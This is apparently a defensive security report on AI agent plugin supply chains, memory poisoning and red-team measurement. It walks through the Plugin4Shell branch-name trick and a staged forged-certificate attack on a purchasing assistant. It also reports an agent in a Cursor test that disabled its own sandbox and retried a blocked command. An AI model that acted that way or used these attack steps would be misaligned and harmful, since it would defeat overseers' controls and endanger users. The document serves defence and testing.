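AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports a flaw of the same name in which Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it.

The attack needs control of the plugin's repository. In three of the agents, it worked like this:

1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and pins it to a commit hash.
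2. The attacker creates a branch in the plugin's repository, gives it that hash as its name, fills it with different code and makes it the default branch.
3. The client asks Git for the hash. Git finds both a branch and a commit that match, and chooses the branch.
4. The client installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

Gemini CLI requested commits differently, but a similar confusion of names led to the same result. The clients never checked whether H(P′) = h, so an attacker did not have to break the hash function. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that compares the loaded commit with the pin and stops if they differ.

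AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, without any action from the victim. The attack still requires the marketplace to act. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the malicious code reaches an installed plugin when the marketplace moves its pin to a new commit.

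AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the loaded commit, which AIR verified on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub answered that its own platform blocks the trick | None found |
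| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had retired the product and wouldn't patch it | None planned |

ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's response that nobody can create a branch on GitHub whose name imitates a commit hash. AIR agrees, but Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts, and Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow such names. GitHub's rule therefore protects Copilot users only if all their plugins come from GitHub. It doesn't protect Gemini CLI users, since the attack there uses a different branch name.

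The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are presumably agents that had the flaw, because an attacker could reach only those with a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled, usually on a host that allowed the branch name. AIR demonstrated working attacks on all four products, but that doesn't show that criminals used them. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers.

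The purchasing company should still update its clients. It can't rely on release notes to know when to update, since the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention this fix. It should also calculate the hash of the installed files itself, so that the pin no longer depends on one vendor's client.

### Does Claude Code pin its plugins?

Red Hat's August article seems to contradict this. It says Claude Code plugins have "no version pinning, no content hash", so anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on its default branch. That can't always be true, because Plugin4Shell bypassed a pin.

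Anthropic's documentation resolves most of the conflict. A marketplace has a catalogue of plugins, and the catalogue's owner can add a commit hash to the entry for any plugin stored in Git. The plugin's developer may have no control over this. If the entry has no hash, Red Hat's description is accurate, and a bad commit can reach everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. If the entry has a hash, the client should install only that commit, but before version 2.1.179 it didn't check that it had done so.

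Red Hat's statement is therefore too broad. A later change to the product can't explain this, because AIR had found the flaw in Claude Code's pinning three months earlier. Red Hat's concern is still justified, because users can pin the catalogue itself only to a branch or tag. Its owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's account, can therefore replace every hash in it. The purchasing company should keep its own catalogue, require a hash in every entry, and limit who can edit it.

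### Who is responsible for a local server's command?

Pinning a plugin doesn't help if an attacker can choose which program the client starts. A client launches a local MCP server by running a command from a settings file. That command could start any program, so whoever can change the file can run code on the machine. The vendor OX Security calls this a design flaw. Anthropic, which created MCP, says the user must approve the change.

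Both positions are partly reasonable. A local server is a program, so something has to start it, and a protocol that permitted only a few commands would block some legitimate servers. But if every developer who builds on the protocol must add the same safeguard, some will forget, as four companies did with Plugin4Shell.

Related disputes show that user approval often protects less than it seems to. In July 2026, the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, a flaw in six coding assistants in which a harmless-looking file was a link to a sensitive one. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Claude Code recognised the link in its reasoning, but its approval prompt showed the user only an edit to a project settings file. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although current versions identify the real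 file. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the flaw as serious and fixed it. In Windsurf, the agent changed the file before the user could accept or reject the change.

Trust prompts for whole folders are even weaker. Anthropic and Microsoft cited such a prompt when they declined Forever Security's reports about files that could read the rest of a developer's disk. Gal Weizman of Forever Security replied that a coding assistant is unusable in an untrusted folder, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'" (Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026)).

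These cases don't settle the argument about MCP commands, but researchers could collect evidence that would:

- **Whether outside text can change the command without a prompt in a client's default settings.** If it can, the user approved nothing, and the client's maker is responsible.
- **Whether the prompt shows the full command and the program it will start.** A user can't give meaningful approval to something the screen conceals.
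- **How often users reject a harmful command among ordinary ones.** If most informed users reject it, Anthropic's position is much stronger.
- **How many existing servers would stop working under a stricter protocol.** If few would, there is little reason to leave the safeguard to each developer.

The purchasing assistant runs on a server, often with nobody watching, so user approval can't protect it, whichever company is right. Administrators should make the settings file read-only for every agent and plugin, and have the operating system block any program not on an approved list.

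### What Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves open

Agent Plugins 1.0, the common format for plugin bundles, standardises the folder's layout and leaves installation and security to each client.

Because the layout is fixed, reviewers know where to find the skills and the commands that start local servers. They also have to read the files meant for other clients, since a hook that does nothing in VS Code could run in another client.

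A client can follow the format and still load the wrong code. Codex and GitHub Copilot both supported the format at launch, and both were on AIR's list of agents with the Plugin4Shell flaw. To find out whether a client verifies pins or isolates plugins, a company has to test it and repeat the test after major updates.

### Isolating the plugin and reviewing updates

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its current task needs. Clients don't necessarily apply it by default. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* states that Claude Code has no sandbox by default, although users can add protections. An agent may also be able to turn a sandbox off. When the sandbox blocked a malicious command in Forever's test of Cursor, the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so. The operating system or a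 separate machine should therefore enforce the isolation, with settings the agent can't change.

How well isolation works depends on the kind of plugin. The company can run a local MCP server in a separate container or virtual machine, with no access to other files. A skill's instructions go straight into the model's input, so the company can't isolate them and has to restrict the agent that loads them instead. If a server runs on the publisher's computers, the company controls only what it sends there. For invoices, a local MCP server is the best of these options.

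Isolation takes time to set up, and some plugins will fail until an administrator adds a permission they need. Staff can test the isolation by replacing the plugin with a harmless program that tries to open the ledger and contact an outside address. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log.

Updates should go through the same process, with automatic updating switched off. Red Hat advises reviewers to read the change rather than its description, because AI tools now write convincing descriptions. Two people should approve changes to anything that starts programs, opens connections or handles credentials. The company also needs a faster route for urgent fixes, or it will keep running a version with a known flaw while the fix waits for review.

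### A permission specification for the invoice reader

The company could write the result of all these decisions on one page:

| Item | Permission |
|---|---|
| Version | One reviewed package, including all its dependencies. The company's software checks the hash before every run |
| Input | One PDF, which the company's software copies into the container |
| Output | Payee, account number, invoice number, date, currency and amount, each in a fixed format |
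| Other files | None. The plugin can write only to a temporary folder, which disappears after each invoice |
| Network | None. The package includes the tax rates |
| Credentials | None, so no payment token or mailbox password |
| Programs | Only the plugin's own program and its PDF library |
| Settings | The plugin can't read or change those of any agent or client |
| Limits | 30 seconds and a fixed amount of memory per invoice |
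| Updates | Manual, after two people have compared the new version with the old one |
| Log | Package hash, input hash, output, and every blocked file or network request |

Under these rules, a malicious invoice reader can't copy contracts, steal keys or redirect the research agent's searches. Because it starts afresh for each invoice, it also can't carry Halden's details into a rival's results. The fixed formats leave little room for a supplier's hidden instructions to reach the orchestrator, but the payee field still needs checking against the supplier register.

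A malicious plugin in a container can still return false data about the invoice it is given. If it returns €4,940 instead of €1,940 for H-207, the payment service should reject the payment because the amount doesn't match the order. The plugin could also report the wrong due date, so that the company pays late, or stop working at the end of the month. A flaw in the container software might also let it escape, which is a reason to keep the ledger and the payment service on other machines.

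The greatest remaining danger is an invoice without an order, such as one for an emergency repair. The payment service has no independent amount to compare with the plugin's result, and the €5,000 limit doesn't stop a payment of €4,940. An employee has to approve these payments, and the approval screen must show the original PDF beside the extracted fields so that the employee can check whether the plugin extracted them correctly.

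## Testing the whole system and cleaning up after an attack

The one-page specification for the invoice reader would keep a malicious version away from the document store. Suppose the company hasn't applied the specification yet, and the invoice reader runs under an account that can write to the store. Someone working for Halden steals the plugin publisher's login and releases a malicious update.

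### One attack through all three routes

| Day | What happens | What could stop it | What the logs should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client installs the malicious update | A pin that the company's own software checks before each run | A package hash that isn't on the approved list |
| 2 | While reading an invoice, the plugin saves a forged laboratory certificate in the document store. It gives Halden's cartridge 80% recycled content | Plugin isolation, or a store that accepts files only from the release process | A blocked write, or a new text with no matching release |
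| 16 | An employee asks the assistant to check the cartridge and pay invoice H-207 if it meets the rule. The research agent retrieves the certificate | Little. The text is fluent, relevant and apparently from an independent source | The certificate's identifier among the five retrieved passages |
| 16 | The research agent reports 80% and names the laboratory as its source | A lookup of the certificate number in the laboratory's own register | A lookup that finds no such certificate |
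| 16 | The orchestrator asks the payment agent to pay €1,940 | Nothing. The employee asked for this payment, so the graph of permitted calls allows it | A normal call |
| 16 | The employee approves, and the payment service pays | An approval screen that shows which account added the certificate | A normal approval and payment |
| 16 | The assistant saves a note that the cartridge meets the rule | A check of the evidence before the note enters memory | A note with the certificate among its sources |
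| 23 | Another employee asks for the best supplier. The assistant reads the note and moves a rival's order to Halden | An approval screen that shows the note's sources | A request that retrieved the note |

A false specification sheet from Halden could have triggered the same payment, but the approval screen would have listed Halden as the only source. The plugin removes that warning because the forged certificate carries the laboratory's name. The forgery works only if the store accepts the origin stated in a file without checking it. If the store's own software records which account wrote each file, the screen can show that the supposed laboratory certificate came from the invoice reader.

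The call, approval and payment on day 16 all look normal in the logs. Searching the logs for their shared request identifier won't reveal the plugin's role, because the plugin planted the certificate two weeks earlier while handling a different request. To trace the payment back to the plugin, an investigator needs the certificate's own identifier and the record of which account wrote it.

Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another layer. For example, a plugin scanner can't detect a forged certificate. Halden's attack crosses several layers, so several controls could stop it. Few tests cover attacks this slow. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that act across sessions, although *MemoryDojo* now tests some of them.

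### Why success rates for separate stages don't multiply

A manager who wants a single number for the chance that the whole attack succeeds can't get it by multiplying published success rates. Qwen Code agreed to run a malicious skill's command in about 72% of runs, Confundo got its false answer 88% of the time, and attacks on an orchestrator running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 65% of the time. The product of these rates is 41%, but that isn't the chance of success against any actual system.

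For three stages A, B and C, the correct formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B once A has happened. The published rates don't measure these conditional chances. The 65% is how often an orchestrator did something that nobody had asked for. In Halden's attack the employee did ask for the payment, so once the research agent reports 80%, paying is ordinary work and will nearly always succeed. The second rate doesn't fit either, because a plugin that writes directly to the store can forge a document's origin or plant fifty copies.

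*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack success rate depends not only on the system under attack but also on what the tester counts as success, which goals the tester chooses, what resources the attacker has, and whether the tester reports one attempt or the best of many. The paper discusses when two rates can be compared, but anyone who multiplies rates needs the same information. Here, "success" meant agreeing to run a command in one experiment, giving a false answer in another, and carrying out a harmful action in the third.

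The product could be wrong even if all three rates came from the same trials. If the stages tended to succeed in the same trials, the whole attack could succeed up to 65% of the time, the lowest of the three rates. If their successes overlapped as little as possible, it would succeed about 25% of the time. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the stages are independent, and they probably aren't when one model both reads the documents and decides what to do about them.

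The company should instead run the entire attack on a copy of the system, from the malicious update to the payment, and count how many payments go through. For each failed run, testers should record the last stage the attack reached. If nearly every run fails at the same stage, the company is relying on one control.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the testers run the attack 10 times and it never succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

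p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten failed attacks are therefore compatible with a system that an attacker can defeat one time in four. In larger tests where all n attacks fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is approximately 3/n. If one attack succeeds, the testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to keep the bound below 1%. They should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the bound too low.

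The trials also have to be independent. Running one forged certificate 299 times shows how often that certificate works, but little about other forged certificates. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) uses 384 different attacks and runs each one 50 times. Using 384 attacks gives an estimate of the average success rate to within 5 percentage points, and repeating each attack 50 times shows how reliably it works. That margin is small enough to compare a 30% rate with a 60% rate, but too large to show that a rate is below 1%.

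In a system with memory, one trial can also change the next. A note saved in trial 12 may help the attack in trial 13, or a warning in the note may block it. Testers should restore the document store, the memory and the plugin's files before each trial. If they are studying how the attack builds up over several weeks, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

### Attackers who adapt

The p in the formula is the success rate of the particular attacks the testers used. An attacker who sees a forged certificate fail and writes a better one is using a different attack, with a different p. The bound for the old attack does not apply to the new one, however many trials the testers ran.

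Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much a failed attack should reassure anyone. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After n independent failures, the odds that the system is unsafe change by the factor

Λ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

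If a skilled team would defeat 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A failure provides no evidence if the team would defeat 90% of both, or if it used an old attack that now fails against every system. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success against an unsafe system (q₁) and a 0.05% chance against a safe one (q₀), 520 failures multiply the odds by only 0.77. Kaur was writing about tests for harmful model output, but the same arithmetic applies to tests involving payments.

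A trial in this formula can be a whole campaign, in which the testers keep changing the attack until they succeed or run out of time. Showing that at most 1% of such campaigns would succeed would take 299 independent campaigns without a success, which would be too expensive for any buyer. Ten without a success would still leave the bound at 26%. The result would also apply only to attackers about as skilled and well funded as the testers.

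Repeating an attack can make it more likely to succeed, even without a new method. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, which reports that attacks on computer use succeeded 8% of the time with one attempt and 50% with "unbounded" attempts. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, nine attempts would have been enough to pass 50%, and further attempts would have pushed the rate towards 100%. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted every attempt, so a tester can't calculate the risk from repeated attempts using only the success rate for one.

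Kaur also points out that failed attempts can't settle whether an attack is possible, but a success that testers can reproduce shows that it is. The company should therefore spend a limited budget on a few testers who know how its defences work and can revise their attacks, and use the large automated test to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

### AgentFence

A company that finds a weakness has to decide whether to replace the model or change the system around it. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the system by running one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent designs based on well-known frameworks. They kept the tasks, tools and budgets the same where they could. Each design worked through 91 research questions over several turns while the researchers gradually introduced attacks from 14 classes.

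They counted a security break only if the record of the run contained evidence of one, such as an agent calling a forbidden tool, using a permitted tool with forbidden inputs, obeying someone without authority, or saving an attacker's instruction as its own goal. They counted a wrong answer only if the record linked it to the attack. To judge this way, a company needs logs of every tool call with its inputs, every read and write of memory, every message between agents, and the permissions in force at the time.

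The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph, which gives agents a structured workflow, to 51% for AutoGPT, which leaves more to the agent. When the researchers loosened one setting at a time, the break rate rose from 18% to 46% for delegation attacks and from 22% to 49% for abuse of code execution. The rate for retrieval poisoning changed by less than 10 percentage points, so tighter permissions and budgets probably won't do much about a forged certificate. Turning off persistent memory in two of the designs reduced breaks from retrieval poisoning and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

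Failures also tended to occur together, which is another reason not to multiply their rates. Designs that confused who had authority were more likely to let an attacker change their goal (a correlation of 0.63) or take over their tools (0.58).

The details need caution because some of the results conflict. One table marks all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, a label that requires a break rate of at least 30%, but the text puts the average for that attack below 20%. The model is also old, and Puppala and colleagues checked only some of their results on a second model. The designs kept the same order there, although the rates changed.

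The method is more useful to the purchasing company than the ranking, because the company can keep its own model and attacks fixed, change one thing (such as whether the assistant saves notes), and run the test again.

### Four layered controls

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a paper from the AIWILD workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies a similar method to defences. Its reduction from 31.2% to 4.2% is probably the most quotable result on protecting a whole multi-agent system. The test system used an orchestrator and five specialist agents to analyse financial documents.

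The researchers wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes and tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. They reported the highest rate among the three models. The system began with only written warnings in its prompts, and the researchers then added four controls, separately and together:

| Controls | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | Average over the 14 routes |
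|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

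The last column weights each category by its number of routes. This reproduces the paper's 31.2% but gives 3.2% for the combined controls instead of the stated 4.2%. The paper must also have left out something about how it counted, because 1.2% of the 200 attacks through messages would be 2.4 attacks. Neither problem changes the main finding that the combined controls did much better than any single control.

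The result for signatures is harder to accept, because a misled agent's false report also carries a valid signature. Signatures could stop most attacks through messages only if the attackers in the test had to forge or alter messages, or if the record of origin was what stopped most of those attacks.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that its controls caused little disruption. They added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. But a task in this system involved 15 messages. If the 2.3% rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, the filter would flag at least one harmless message in about 30% of tasks, and an employee would have to deal with it.

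The researchers revised attacks that failed against the prompt warnings, but they didn't adapt them to the four controls. The 4.2% rate therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the defences. The paper cites a review in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The researchers also left out compromised plugins, so they didn't test how Halden's attack begins.

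### Checking coverage with OWASP's list

Testers can easily forget a type of attack. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 experts and organisations according to OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of the entries to real incidents or demonstrated attacks, such as EchoLeak. The company can turn each entry into a question that a test can answer:

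| OWASP risk | Question for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Can text in a certificate change the research agent's task? |
| Tool misuse | Can the mail agent send confidential prices with its permitted tool? |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Does the payment service reject the research agent's token? |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Does a changed invoice reader fail to start? |
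| Unexpected code execution | Can a file or message make the server run a new program? |
| Memory and context poisoning | Can staff find and delete every note based on a false document? |
| Insecure communication between agents | Can an outsider forge or resend a payment instruction? |
| Cascading failures | Can one false figure lead to a payment and a new order without a fresh check? |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Do employees notice when the evidence comes from the wrong account? |
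| Rogue agents | Can staff detect and stop an agent that acts outside its task? |

Halden's attack involves at least four of these: the supply chain, memory, cascading failures and misplaced trust. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an almost identical example of misplaced trust. A poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment meets the rules, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment.

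A completed checklist shows that somebody considered each risk, but not that the controls work, individually or together. The company could honestly tick "supply chain" because it scans plugins and "memory" because it filters supplier uploads, yet never check whether a plugin can write to the document store. For each tick, it should record the test, the date, the number of trials and the version of the system.

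The list may also have gaps. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agentic guidance scored highest, with 65.3% coverage. They scored all of the guidance, not just the ten entries on the list, and used generative AI to draft the threats. They also say that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall unless they measured the two differently. The company's own table of who can write to each component is a better guide to what the list leaves out.

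### Cleaning up in the right order

Suppose the laboratory tells the company on day 30 that it never issued the certificate. Staff will want to delete it immediately, but they should do several other things first:

1. **Stop consequential actions.** Staff suspend payments, orders and outgoing mail at the services themselves, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop. If they investigate first, the assistant can pay more invoices on the same false evidence.

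2. **Preserve the logs.** They copy the logs, document store, memory, settings and plugin files to a place that no agent or plugin can change. If they clean up first, they may destroy the only record of what the plugin wrote and have to guess what else to delete. The exception is a stolen key that the attacker is using at that moment, which they should revoke immediately while a colleague copies the logs.

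3. **Revoke credentials.** This covers every password, key and token that the plugin's account could read, and any tokens issued from them. If staff only remove the plugin, the attacker can still log in from elsewhere. They should also wait until the plugin is gone before putting new credentials on the server, or it can copy those too.

4. **Remove every installed copy of the plugin.** Staff search servers, employees' computers, the company's plugin catalogue and the images it uses to set up new machines. They also check programs and settings that the plugin could have changed. Removal from a public registry isn't enough, since installed copies of postmark-mcp kept working after its developer deleted it. One remaining copy could plant the certificate again the day after staff delete it.

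5. **Delete the poisoned entries and the memories derived from them.** Staff start with every document that the plugin's account wrote. They find each request that retrieved one of these, then each note or file that the assistant saved during those requests, and repeat the search from there until it finds nothing new. If they delete only the certificate, the note from day 16 will keep recommending Halden. Some of the notes will be harmless, so staff can set them aside and have the assistant write them again from clean sources. If the logs don't show what each request retrieved, the safest choice is to restore a backup from before day 1 and lose a month of legitimate notes.

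6. **Rebuild the index.** The retriever's index may still hold chunks of the deleted files. Rebuilding it before step 5 would put the poisoned notes straight into the new index.

7. **Retest.** On a copy of the repaired system, testers repeat Halden's attack and variations on it, and search for the certificate's contents in different words. They also run the ordinary questions from the document-store test, because the clean-up may have removed genuine documents. Payments should resume only after this. If they resume earlier, the next real invoice becomes the test.

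Sotiropoulos recommends logging the origin of everything so that a company can respond quickly. In this case, those logs would let the company delete a handful of notes instead of a month's worth.

These steps don't undo what the assistant has done outside the system. Staff need to use the preserved logs to list every payment, email and order that relied on a poisoned document. They can start as soon as they have copied the logs. The rival's order should come first, because that supplier may already be selling the stock to someone else.
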